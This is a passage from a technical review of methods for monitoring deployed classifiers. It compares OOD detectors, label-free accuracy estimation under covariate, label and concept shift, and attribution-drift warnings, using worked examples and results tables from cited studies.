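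The inner part doesn't use the class scores, but its AUC is still somewhat higher than that of energy. Combining it with the output part raises the AUC from about 0.85 to 0.92, which suggests that the two parts detect different images. GAIA-A therefore seems to work well because it combines a confidence signal with a separate signal from inside the network.

GAIA-Z overlaps less with confidence. Doubling all the class scores from (4, 2, 1) to (8, 4, 2) raises the MSP from 0.84 to 0.98 and changes the energy, but zero gradients stay zero, so GAIA-Z doesn't change. Its relation to attribution is less clear. A gradient can't pass back through a ReLU unit whose output is zero, so GAIA-Z must partly reflect how many units in the later layers are active. Counting the active units directly would need no gradients and might detect OOD images just as well.

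### GradNorm and the role of gradients

Researchers have already done this kind of test on GradNorm, an older detector that Huang, Geng and Li (2021) introduced in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. GradNorm measures the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution, takes the gradient of that divergence with respect to the last layer's weights, and adds up the absolute values. A familiar image should give a higher total. The gradient is with respect to the weights, not the features, so it isn't an attribution.

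Huang and colleagues show that this total splits into two factors:

$$\text{GradNorm} = \frac{1}{C}\Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_j |1 - C p_j|\Big)$$

Here h is the feature vector that enters the last layer. The second factor contains the same term $1 - C p_j$ as GAIA-A and is a confidence score. With three classes, it ranges from 0 for equal probabilities to 4 for certainty, and class scores of (4, 2, 1) give 3.06. GradNorm is therefore a confidence score multiplied by the size of the feature vector, and both can be computed without a gradient.

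On ImageNet, GradNorm had an FPR95 of 54.7% and an AUC of 0.863, compared with 71.0% and 0.827 for energy. The confidence factor alone had an AUC of 0.817 and the feature factor alone 0.747, so most of GradNorm's advantage came from combining them.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, replaced GradNorm's confidence factor with other scores. On the same ImageNet benchmark, multiplying the energy score by the size of the feature vector gave an AUC of 0.879, against 0.864 for GradNorm, and did better on all four sets of OOD images. On six pairings of smaller datasets, GradNorm averaged 0.906, while its confidence factor alone averaged 0.935 and MSP averaged 0.932.

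Igoe and colleagues conclude that GradNorm works because it combines the network's features with its output, and that the gradients add nothing special. This is convincing for GradNorm, whose formula contains only those two parts. It doesn't establish the same for GAIA, whose gradients pass through several layers and don't reduce to such a simple product. Still, it suggests that GAIA should be tested against a combination of energy and feature size, not just energy. The comparison with GradNorm on ImageNet is close to such a test, and there GAIA-A scored 0.919 to GradNorm's 0.863.

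### An independent retest

In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) used the original GAIA code to compare GAIA with confidence scores on publicly available networks. For each training set, they chose one network trained only on that data and another first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, then fine-tuned. The table labels the second kind "pretrained" and again shows FPR95 with the AUC in brackets.

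| Training data | Network | MSP | Energy | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 47.2% (0.906) | 31.0% (0.909) | 12.8% (0.971) | 20.5% (0.962) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 71.7% (0.821) | 66.0% (0.843) | 51.3% (0.886) | 62.6% (0.858) |
| ImageNet | BiT-S | 75.7% (0.715) | 56.6% (0.839) | 75.0% (0.727) | 47.8% (0.879) |
| CIFAR-10 | BiT-M, pretrained | 34.2% (0.862) | 49.4% (0.780) | 66.3% (0.735) | 27.8% (0.940) |
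| CIFAR-100 | BiT-M, pretrained | 69.0% (0.821) | 58.4% (0.855) | 78.7% (0.640) | 69.8% (0.813) |
| ImageNet | BiT-M, pretrained | 88.1% (0.617) | 77.8% (0.676) | 84.6% (0.687) | 93.7% (0.474) |

On the networks without pretraining, the better GAIA variant still beats both confidence scores, but by less than in 2023. Its lead over energy in FPR95 falls from 37 to 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 54 to 15 on CIFAR-100 and from 34 to 9 on ImageNet. Part of the drop on CIFAR comes from the network, because Jinggang Chen and colleagues used a ResNet34 they had trained themselves, and Seleznova and colleagues couldn't reproduce its results with the standard version. The sets of OOD images also differ somewhat.

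GAIA loses most of its advantage on the pretrained networks. GAIA-A still performs best on CIFAR-10, but the energy score beats both variants on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the energy score has the lowest FPR95, and GAIA-A does worse than random guessing.

Seleznova and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a network general features that respond more smoothly to unfamiliar images, which suppresses the irregularities that GAIA detects. This fits the results for GAIA-A on ImageNet, where its AUC falls from 0.879 to 0.474. It fits GAIA-Z less well, because GAIA-Z has an AUC below 0.75 on all four BiT networks, including the one without pretraining, and does well only on the two ResNet-34s. Architecture may therefore matter more than pretraining. One possible reason is that BiT networks normalize their units in groups, so each unit affects the others in its group and fewer gradients are exactly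 zero.

The ImageNet rows also count against using attributions as a backup for confidence scores. MSP, energy and GAIA-A all do worse on the pretrained network, and GAIA-A drops the most.

Seleznova and colleagues also ran a harder test, with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD images. On ResNet-34, the AUC was 0.869 for GAIA-A and 0.846 for GAIA-Z, against 0.839 for the MSP and 0.815 for energy. On the pretrained network, GAIA-A got 0.887 and the MSP 0.857, while GAIA-Z dropped to 0.530. GAIA-A therefore had a modest lead of about 0.03 over the MSP on both networks. The familiar-looking images in this test are probably closer to what a deployed model encounters than pictures of textures are.

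GAIA is also slower than the MSP. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, the MSP processed 5,565 images per second, GAIA-Z 489 and GAIA-A 247. The difference was smaller on ImageNet with the BiT-S network, where the rates were 475, 390 and 245, respectively.

### Transformers

Most evidence about GAIA comes from convolutional networks. Jinggang Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it performs worse on vision transformers, and blame positional encodings, the numbers that represent each image patch's position. Seleznova and colleagues left GAIA out of their transformer benchmark because it couldn't be applied directly. The confidence scores did well in that benchmark, with an AUC of 0.838 for the MSP and 0.902 for energy on a ViT trained on ImageNet.

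GAIA-Z has a more basic problem with transformers. Vision transformers usually replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth curve whose slope is almost never exactly zero. Nearly all the gradients would then be non-zero for every image, so counting them would do little to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

Attribution methods for transformers have improved since 2023. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) extends one of them to positional encodings, which Jinggang Chen and colleagues had named as the obstacle. In its tests on an image transformer, explanations based on position alone identified important pixels about as well as an established method that ignores position. But these tests measure the quality of the explanations, and a method that explains familiar images well may not produce abnormal explanations for unfamiliar ones. An attribution detector for transformers would need to be compared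 separately with the MSP and energy.

Seleznova and colleagues' own detector, GradPCA, does work on transformers. It averages the weight gradients of each class over the training data and measures how much of a new image's gradient lies in the space these averages span. On the ViT, its AUC was 0.914, only slightly above the 0.902 for energy. Like GradNorm, it uses weight gradients, so its results provide little evidence about whether attributions help.

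### Using contributions to improve confidence

Some newer methods use gradients or contributions to correct confidence scores rather than replace them. In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) found that the gradients that raise the predicted class's score point in similar directions around a familiar image and in conflicting directions around an OOD one. Their method suppresses the features that inflate confidence in OOD images and estimates the new class scores without running the network again.

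Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much each last-layer weight contributes to a class score. If $h_i$ is a feature entering the last layer and $W_{ik}$ is its weight for class k, the contribution is $W_{ik} h_i$. These contributions add up to the class score, apart from a constant, so they are a true decomposition of it, though across internal features rather than pixels. Xu and Yang observed that a few large contributions usually dominate a prediction, and that an OOD image that happens to trigger one of them can get a high class score. Their method caps every contribution during training and use, then computes the energy score as usual.

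Suppose one image has contributions of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3. Both add up to 4, so the images get the same confidence score despite their different attributions. Capping each contribution at 1.5 lowers the first total to 2.5 and leaves the second at 4, so their confidence scores then differ.

Xu and Yang compared this method with the energy score of normally trained networks on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that separates OOD images similar to the training data ("near") from more obviously different ones ("far"). On CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.876 to 0.916 for near images and from 0.912 to 0.946 for far ones. There was almost no gain on a larger dataset, a 200-class version of ImageNet, where the AUC rose from 0.909 to 0.915 for far images and stayed at 0.825 for near ones. The method also requires retraining the model.

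### Unknown classes and shifted images of known ones

In all these comparisons, the OOD images belong to classes the network doesn't know. Jinggang Chen and colleagues make this part of their definition of OOD. Huang and colleagues state that they aim to detect images on which the model should make no prediction, not covariate shift, where it should generalize. A classifier of ten kinds of object always misclassifies a house number, so a detector prevents an error whenever it flags an OOD image.

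Unlike images of unknown classes, shifted images of known classes may still be classified correctly. If a camera starts producing blurred photographs and the network still recognizes 80 out of 100, a detector that flags all 100 raises 80 needless alarms, even though its performance is perfect by the standards of OOD detection. Attribution gradients might become disordered whenever an image is blurred, or only when the network fails to recognize the blurred object. Benchmarks with unknown classes can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

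These benchmarks also give a detector full credit for accepting an in-distribution image that the network has misclassified. Seleznova and colleagues argue that an input should count as in-distribution only if the model can classify it correctly, which would bring OOD detection much closer to detecting harm. But in their own tests, they follow the usual convention and divide images by dataset, whether or not the network classifies them correctly.

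## Whether an alarm means more errors

When a monitor raises an alarm, the model's owner wants to know whether the model is making more mistakes. Benchmarks with unknown classes don't test this, because the model misclassifies every out-of-distribution image in them. When the new cases belong to classes the model was trained on, finding out requires labels the owner doesn't have, and unlabelled data can't always replace them.

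### Two populations with the same inputs

Suppose the toy income model is wrong about 30% of degree holders and 10% of everyone else. Half the reference population holds a degree, so the model's error rate is 20%. In the new data, 75% of people hold degrees. The table shows two populations that fit this description, one produced by a covariate shift and the other by a label shift in which the share of high earners doubles from 40% to 80%.

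| | Reference data | New data, covariate shift | New data, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a degree | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Degree holders above $50,000 | 70% | 70% | 93% |
| Others above $50,000 | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Model's error | 20% | 25% | 15% |

The inputs are the same in both new populations, so the predictions, confidence scores and attributions are too. With a tolerance of four percentage points, the covariate shift is harmful, while the label shift makes the model more accurate. Any label-free detector raises an alarm equally often on both. If it catches the harmful shift 90% of the time, it also raises a false alarm on the harmless one 90% of the time. Collecting more unlabelled data wouldn't help, because the two populations would still look the same.

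Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without assumptions about the model, one can work out its accuracy on new data only if the labelled reference data and the new inputs together determine how inputs relate to labels in the new data. If two relations are possible, some model will be more accurate under one than under the other. This problem may not affect a particular model. The original toy model errs on 20% of degree holders and 20% of everyone else, and its error would stay at 20% under both kinds of shift.

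In the 2023 version of their paper on explanation shift, Mougan and colleagues cite the impossibility results and say their work does not overcome them. They acknowledge that their method can't detect concept shift or predict how much accuracy a model has lost, and offer it as a way to understand how the model interacts with the new data. Mougan Navarro repeats both limits in the thesis.

### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

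If the owner knows the shift is a covariate shift, she can estimate the new error by importance weighting, which gives more weight to reference cases whose inputs have become more common. In the example, degree holders have gone from 50% to 75% of the population, so each counts 1.5 times, and everyone else counts 0.5 times. The estimated error is 0.5 × 1.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10% = 25%, which matches the true new error.

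The reference data must also contain every kind of input that appears in the new data. If 20% of the new population held a type of degree that nobody in the reference data had, the model's error on that group could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall error would then be uncertain by 20 percentage points, even if the relation between inputs and labels had not changed.

If she knows that it is a label shift, she can use the reference data, in which 87.5% of high earners and 25% of low earners held degrees. If π is the new share of high earners, then 0.875π + 0.25(1 − π) must equal 0.75, so π is 0.8. The model is wrong about the 12.5% of high earners without degrees and the 25% of low earners with them, so she estimates an error of 15%, which is also correct.

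Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out one of the assumptions. If 95% of the new population held degrees, the shift could not be a pure label shift, because only 87.5% would hold degrees even if everyone were a high earner. If 75% did, both explanations would remain possible, and she would have to choose between them using what she knows about the population.

The same problem arises for prediction sets, which list several possible classes and should contain the correct one at a stated rate. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes unlimited unlabelled new inputs. Even then, when both the inputs and their relation to the labels change, one has to measure the rate with labels or justify it with a further assumption.

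### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy on new data is the model's average confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated detector with an average confidence of 0.9, which should be right about 90% of the time. In the income example, a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.7 for degree holders and 0.9 for everyone else. Its average confidence on the new data is 0.75, which matches its accuracy after the covariate shift but is ten points below its accuracy after the label shift.

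Since many models are overconfident, their raw confidence needs correcting. One correction, called difference of confidences, measures by how much average confidence exceeds accuracy on the reference data and subtracts the same amount on the new data. Garg and colleagues proposed another, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled reference data.
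2. Find a threshold such that the share of reference cases with confidence above it equals that accuracy.
3. Estimate the accuracy on new data as the share of new cases with confidence above the same threshold.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten reference cases right, with these confidences:

- Reference: 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.60, 0.51
- New: 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.86, 0.81, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52

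Eight reference cases are above a threshold of 0.75. Six of the new cases are above it, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. Average confidence has fallen only from 82.3% to 77.6%, so difference of confidences gives an estimate of 75.3%. ATC assumes only that the number of cases above the threshold still matches the number of correct predictions, not that those cases are the ones the model gets right.

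Garg and colleagues report that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods across several image and text datasets. But it did poorly on novel subpopulations, meaning groups within a known class that were missing from the training data.

According to the radar paper, both average confidence and ATC require covariate shift, but even that isn't always enough. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 on every photograph, and correctly labels 90% of those taken by day and 70% of those taken at night. On an equal mix, its accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence. If all the new photographs are taken at night, average confidence still gives an estimate of 80%, but the accuracy is 70%. This is a covariate shift, since the correct label for each photograph is the same as before. The estimate fails because the model was calibrated only on average across day and night photographs,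 not on each group separately.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested several of these corrections on image classifiers with known accuracy, and also tried calibrating each predicted class separately. Two of the three tasks used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some training classes were 100 times rarer than others, with 95 artificial distortions of each test set. The third used a skin-lesion classifier trained on one collection of images and tested on seven from other institutions. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

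| Method | One setting for all classes | Separate setting per class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| ATC | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 4.5 | 2.9 |

ATC is clearly better than difference of confidences, but its average error is 4.4 points, so an owner with a tolerance of five points would often be unable to tell a harmful shift from a harmless one. Calibrating each class separately reduces the error, but it is still large when the mix of classes changes a lot. When the new CIFAR-10 data contained only the two rarest training classes, the average error was 27.0 points with a single setting for all classes and 21.7 with a separate setting for each.

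Doctors may care more about sensitivity, the share of actual cases that the model finds. The average error in estimating it was 20.4 points with a single setting and 15.0 with separate ones, both too large for monitoring missed diagnoses. Li and colleagues also ran the methods on other confidence scores, including energy and entropy, and found that combining several scores gave the most reliable estimates.

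Some methods use information that a single model's confidence doesn't contain. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) measures both confidence and how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. If a broken camera makes a classifier call every picture a dog with a confidence of 0.95, average confidence stays high but the spread falls sharply. The same would happen if the new pictures really were all dogs, so this signal depends on an assumption about the mix of classes.

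*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models and measures how well the original model's prediction agrees with the combined prediction. It then sets a threshold on the reference data, as ATC does. A second model can reveal the first model's confident mistakes, unless it makes the same mistakes.

### Models trained to disagree

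The members of an ordinary ensemble disagree only if they happen to learn different rules. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, instead propose a detector, the Detectron, that trains models to agree with the deployed model on the training data but disagree with it on the new inputs. If such models are easy to find, the training data don't determine the right predictions on the new inputs.

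The method trains a model of the same type as the deployed one, using the original labelled data together with the new inputs. The loss rewards correct predictions on the training data and low probability for the deployed model's prediction on each new input. Being right on the training data takes priority. With ten new inputs, for example, each disagreement has a weight of 1/11, so contradicting all ten counts for less than getting one more training example right. The method then trains further models that concentrate on the new inputs the earlier ones did not contradict. The disagreement rate is the share of new inputs on which at least one of these models differs from the deployed model.

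A flexible model can learn to disagree on almost anything, so Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure on unseen reference data. The detector raises an alarm if the disagreement rate is significantly higher on the new inputs than on the reference data. They report that the detector outperformed existing methods at detecting covariate shift on image and tabular data, especially with small samples, down to ten new inputs. It works with neural networks and boosted trees, but each test requires the training data and several new models.

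The theorem is about covariate shift, though, not harm. Suppose a fixed model is compared with the deployed model on ten new inputs and ten unseen reference inputs. If there has been no shift, the probability that the two models disagree more often on the new inputs is at most 41%, because the opposite result is equally likely and ties are possible. A higher probability therefore proves that the inputs have changed, but not that the deployed model has become less accurate.

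In the earlier example, two features are always equal in the training data. A model trained to disagree with the deployed model can rely on the feature that the deployed model doesn't use, and contradict it on half of the new cases. The Detectron would then raise an alarm whether the deployed model is still perfect or wrong half the time. This alarm is more informative than one about a change in an unused feature, because it concerns inputs on which models that fit the training data can disagree, but it shows only that the deployed model could be wrong.

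Like the other label-free signals, the Detectron can't detect a pure concept shift, because disagreement is no easier to achieve on the new inputs than on the reference inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also use disagreement between predictive models, and they require a monitor to raise no alarm if the model still performs well. No monitor can meet this requirement for every possible shift, so they derive guarantees for theirs under stated conditions. They tested it on hospital data and standard benchmarks.

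### Tracking estimated error over time

The sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas lets a model's owner check for harm as often as she likes, but it needs a label for each prediction it uses. A second model, trained on reference data to predict when the first is wrong, could supply estimates to replace the true errors. The test would then need no new labels, and its bounds would still account for repeated checking.

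However, those bounds would apply to the estimated error. In the toy concept shift, the true error rises from 20% to 27.5%, but the inputs don't change, so the estimate stays at 20% and the test raises no alarm. The estimate can also cause false alarms. If a harmless shift raises the true error by two points and the estimator overstates the rise by four, the estimated rise is six points, which exceeds a tolerance of five. Collecting more data would tighten the bounds around the estimate without correcting it.

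A few labels can correct the estimate, which is the idea behind the prediction-powered monitor of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose the estimated error is 22% on 10,000 new cases. The owner obtains labels for a random 400, on which the estimated error is 21% and the true error is 29%. Adding the eight-point difference to 22% gives a corrected estimate of 30%. This works for any kind of shift, including concept shift, if the labelled cases are representative. A lender that learns outcomes only for the loans it approved doesn't have a representative sample.

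### Attributing lost performance to features

Attributions can also help explain estimated harm. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) propose explanatory performance estimation (XPE) in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*. XPE estimates how much a shift has reduced a model's performance and divides that loss among the features. ShapShift instead divides a change in the average prediction.

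XPE first matches the new cases with reference cases using optimal transport, which minimizes the total distance between matched cases. It assumes each new case has the same label as its match. It then calculates how the model's loss changes when only some of the features take their new values, and uses Shapley values to divide the total change among the features.

Suppose the income field breaks on a loan form, and XPE matches an affected applicant with a similar reference applicant who repaid. The model's loss is 0.2 with the reference applicant's values and 1.0 with the new applicant's. It is 0.9 if only income takes its new value, and 0.2 if only age does. Income therefore adds 0.7 if it changes before age and 0.8 if it changes after. The average, 0.75, is income's share of the 0.8 increase in loss, and age's share is the remaining 0.05.

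The method works if the shift changes the inputs without changing the labels, as dirt on a lens does. Decker and colleagues prove that if losses are at most 1 and the chance of each label differs by at most ε between matched inputs, the estimated loss is within 2ε of the true loss. In the toy concept shift, a degree holder's chance of earning above $50,000 falls from 80% to 65%, so ε is 0.15 and the estimate could be off by up to 0.30.

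XPE can misestimate the error when the mix of applicants changes, even if the change is a pure covariate shift. When the share of degree holders rises from 50% to 75%, optimal transport has to match a quarter of the new population, all degree holders, with people without degrees. XPE gives these degree holders the labels of their matches, so only 10% of them are labeled high earners, while the model predicts that all of them are. In the example at the start of this section, XPE would estimate an error of 40%, although the true error is 25%. XPE is therefore better suited to shifts caused by faulty sensors or missing values than to those caused by a lender entering a new market.

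Decker and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't need labels. It replaces the loss with the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, so it explains a change in confidence. In a thesis chapter on declining performance, Mougan Navarro similarly uses a second model to predict the first model's uncertainty, and attributions to find the causes. Both methods use confidence to raise the warning and attributions to explain it.

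Decker and colleagues used two baselines, both simpler ways to find the features responsible. The first is the change in each feature's Shapley value between matched cases, a proxy for monitoring changes in attributions. The second is the ordinary attributions of features whose distributions have shifted according to a KS test.

They ran the methods on four sets of small images, including organ scans and chest X-rays, with eight distortions such as fog, noise and spatter. For each method, they checked whether the pixels with high attributions were the ones whose restoration reduced the model's true loss. On four tabular datasets, they deleted a quarter of the values in a random column, filled the gaps with the column's mean, and checked whether the column's attribution followed the true change in loss. The table shows the mean correlation between attribution and true change in loss over all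 the reported combinations.

| Method | Images | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| XPE | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Entropy version of XPE | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Change in attributions | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Attributions of shifted features | 0.07 | −0.04 |

On images, XPE detected harmful changes far better than comparing attributions did. A feature's attribution can change a lot without affecting the loss, and the attribution comparison uses absolute changes, so it can't distinguish a change that helps from one that hurts. On tabular data, where owners are most likely to use explanation shift, no method did well. The entropy version had the highest average, but on one of the four datasets it did worse than the attribution comparison for both models. Decker and colleagues' claim that their two methods were consistently superior in all scenarios is therefore too strong.

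In another check on the images, the researchers removed the 5% of pixels to which each method attributed the most error, then retrained the model. With XPE, 20% to 48% of the performance drop remained on three of the image sets, but 96% remained on the chest X-rays. Finding the pixels that explain an individual error therefore doesn't necessarily make it possible to restore the model's performance by removing them.

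They also trained a classifier of spoken digits on men's voices only and tested it on men, women and an even mix of both. As the share of women rose, XPE and its entropy version assigned a larger share of their attribution to the frequencies that distinguish men's voices from women's. The results of the two baselines didn't change. This suggests that XPE can identify a gap in the training data, although they didn't compare the attributions with the actual loss of accuracy.

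These results concern which features to blame, not when to raise an alarm. They also don't directly test explanation shift, which compares whole distributions of attributions rather than matching individual cases. Li and colleagues compared accuracy estimates from the MSP and energy with true accuracy, including on medical images, but didn't test attributions. Mougan and colleagues' experiments on census groups left out the MSP and energy and didn't report the model's errors. So none of these studies shows whether explanation shift or confidence is the better guide to harm on the same shifts.

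### Precision lost without a change in the inputs

The mental-health simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* shows a model failing through concept shift alone. The model uses a survey of technology workers to predict whether someone has sought treatment. The simulation gradually weakens the link between treatment and how much a person's mental health interferes with their work, as if people had begun to treat themselves, but doesn't change how the inputs are generated. Precision falls from 0.78 to 0.69, with a low of 0.64 in between.

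The study ran three kinds of label-free monitor on the input data. The first used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the distance between each feature's distribution and its distribution in the reference data. The second ran KS tests, which found no significant change in the three most important features. The third used principal component analysis (PCA) to compress the inputs to a few dimensions and measured how well it could reconstruct them. This monitor never raised an alarm.

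The Jensen–Shannon monitor raised alarms at 14 of the 21 steps, although the paper says at one point that no monitor raised any. It did so at eight of the ten steps with precision below 0.70 and at six of the other eleven, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 22 features and only 500 people per step, random variation often pushes at least one feature over the threshold. An owner who treated these alarms as signs of harm would have been right more than half the time, but only because the model was failing for much of the simulation.

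The study didn't run a confidence, ensemble or explanation shift monitor. But none of them could have done better than chance, because their signals depend only on the inputs and on fixed models. The simulation therefore doesn't help to choose between attributions and confidence.

Ranking features by attribution could also help an owner decide where a few new labels would be most useful. Before deployment, the study ranked the features by their average absolute Shapley value and weakened the link between each of the top five and treatment by up to half. Precision stayed below 0.70 for three steps in a row only when the link for work interference, the top feature, was weakened, starting at 28%. Work interference had an average value of 2.06, six times that of the next feature, so its value did set it apart from the four features that turned out to be harmless. The paper nevertheless presents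 the result as a weakness of Shapley values, because those four also ranked high.

### How many alarms are about harm

Singh measured both how often monitors detect a real shift and how often they raise false alarms on unshifted data. The experiment gradually added between 5 and 20 years to people's ages in census income data. With batches of 200 people, KS tests raised an alarm on 30% of the days with a 5-year shift and 90% of the days with a 20-year shift. A classifier two-sample test detected neither the 5-year nor the 10-year shift, and raised an alarm on 46% of the days with the 20-year shift.

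The KS tests raised false alarms on an average of only 0.2 days out of 30, whereas testing fourteen features at the 5% level should produce them on about 15 days, or 1.5 with the Bonferroni correction. The experiment therefore probably used a stricter alarm rule than the paper describes, which might also explain why the correction made no difference.

Singh counts every alarm during a shift as correct and doesn't measure the income model's error. For an owner who wants alarms only for harmful shifts, many of these could be false alarms. Suppose that out of 100 batches, 90 have no shift, eight have a harmless shift and two have a harmful one. A monitor with the KS tests' reported rates would raise, on average, 0.6 alarms on the unshifted batches, 7.2 on the harmless shifts and 1.8 on the harmful ones. Only 19% of its alarms would be for harmful shifts, even though it would raise alarms on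 fewer than 1% of unshifted batches.

Most of the unnecessary alarms in this example come from harmless shifts, so a stricter significance level would help little. A monitor that raised no alarm for three quarters of the harmless shifts and still detected 90% of the harmful ones would raise 4.2 alarms, 43% of them for harmful shifts. Both attributions and confidence scores could achieve some of this by filtering out changes in features that the model doesn't use. Finding out which does it better would require counting each monitor's alarms on harmful and harmless shifts separately.

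## Whether attributions change before the model fails

If labels take months to arrive, an alarm is useful even when it comes with the first errors. An earlier alarm is better, because the owner can retrain or withdraw the model before it does harm. Nigenda and colleagues say that attribution drift can give an "early signal" of lost accuracy, and Amazon built its attribution monitor on this idea. (According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, existing customers can keep using the monitor, but Amazon plans no new features.) Testing whether the signal is early requires recording both when the attributions change and when the model fails.

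In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) tested whether attributions change before the model fails, using models that classify graphs. Graphs are networks of nodes joined by edges, such as bank accounts joined by payments. The warning time is the number of steps from the attribution alarm to the model's failure, and it is negative if the alarm comes after the failure.

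### A model with a backup

Suppose a model can recognise a fraud ring from either of two patterns of payments, A or B, and fraudsters gradually stop using A. The model stays correct as long as B remains, but its attributions gradually move from A to B, as they did for the lender whose applicants had bank balances but no credit history. If fraudsters later stop using B too, the model fails. The warning time is at most the period when the model depended on B alone.

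Szandala and Raczkowski checked this sequence in simulations. A stopped being useful a median of 33 steps before accuracy fell. The attributions changed one or two steps after A stopped being useful, and accuracy fell within one step of B disappearing.

### Coverage as a measure of harm

Szandala and Raczkowski mostly measured failure with conformal prediction, which builds a prediction set (a list of possible classes) for each case. The method first scores labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on. Each score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct class, and the threshold is a value that about 90% of the scores don't exceed. The prediction set for a new case includes every class whose score is within the threshold. With a threshold of 0.35, for example, that means every class with a probability of at least 0.65.

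Coverage, the share of the sets that contain the correct class, is at least 90% as long as new cases follow the same distribution as the labelled ones. It can fall a long way after a shift. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five models for chronic kidney disease met a 90% target on the original test data, but coverage was below 25% for all five on a second group of patients.

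Measuring coverage requires labels, so Szandala and Raczkowski used it only to judge the monitors. Coverage is a stricter standard than accuracy. In their main simulations, the median threshold was 0.018. At that threshold, a set contained the correct class only if the model gave that class a probability of at least 0.982, so a correct prediction made with 95% confidence counted as a failure.

### Lost and redistributed importance

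The explainer gives each edge of a graph a weight between 0 and 1. In tabular data, a monitor can follow the attribution of one feature, such as income, from month to month. But in a changing graph, nodes appear and disappear, so "the edge between nodes 3 and 7" may refer to something different at each step. Shuffling the node numbers, which doesn't change the graphs themselves, moved a statistic based on individual edges by 0.69.

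Szandala and Raczkowski therefore group edges by role, which depends on how many connections the nodes at each end have. Shuffling the numbers doesn't affect the roles. They then compute two signals, which they call channels:

- The mass channel measures how much weight the most important roles have lost. If their total falls from 10 to 8, the signal is 0.2.
- The distributional channel measures how far the roles' shares of the weight have moved. If three roles go from 60%, 30% and 10% to 40%, 30% and 30%, the signal is again 0.2.

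If every weight halves, the mass channel rises to 0.5 and the distributional channel stays at zero. If weight moves between two important roles, only the distributional channel changes.

The mass channel compares the current weight with how often each role occurred in the reference data, so it rises when important edges disappear as well as when the model changes what it relies on. Szandala and Raczkowski tested a version that corrects for the current number of edges. When A's nodes disappeared, its median warning time was 6.5 steps, compared with 13 for the mass channel. About half of the mass channel's warning time in that test therefore came from missing edges.

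### Warning times in simulated drift

Each simulation ran for 130 steps, with 64 graphs of 25 nodes per step. The model had to recognise graphs containing densely connected groups of nodes. Most of these graphs contained both A and B, but 35% contained only B, which encouraged the model to learn B as well. The drift lasted from step 55 to step 115. In the gradual versions, A faded first and B later.

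Szandala and Raczkowski recorded their expectations before running the main experiments. They expected a warning from all four gradual drifts and none if A and B collapsed together. The table shows median warning times in steps, from 30 runs of each kind.

| Drift | Expected warning | Mass channel | Both channels | Runs with a warning, both channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's edges thin out | Yes | 9 | 14.5 | 87% |
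| A's edges move to new nodes | Yes | −14 | 8.5 | 73% |
| A's nodes disappear | Yes | 13 | 13 | 93% |
| A's nodes disappear and irrelevant edges appear | Yes | 8 | 8 | 70% |
| A and B collapse together | No | −1 | 0 | 13% |

The mass channel failed when A's edges moved to new nodes, because the new edges had the same role as the old ones and the total barely changed. Szandala and Raczkowski added the distributional channel after seeing this failure, so the 8.5 steps are weaker evidence than the other results. They set the distributional channel's threshold using 20 runs with a harmless change. It raised one false alarm in ten further runs, compared with none in 30 for the mass channel.

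They also made the background edges denser while leaving A and B unchanged. Coverage collapsed in all 30 runs under this covariate shift. The mass channel missed the shift every time, which they had predicted on the grounds that the model's reasoning hadn't changed. But the distributional channel, which uses the same attributions, detected it in 29 of the 30 runs, so the attributions had changed in a way that the mass channel discards.

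Szandala and Raczkowski removed A from the reference graphs and measured each model's accuracy. The results varied, even though all the models had trained on the same kind of data. For the 18 models whose accuracy stayed at 96% or higher, the mass channel's median warning time was between 14 and 29 steps, depending on the drift. For the other 12, the median was −3.5 steps.

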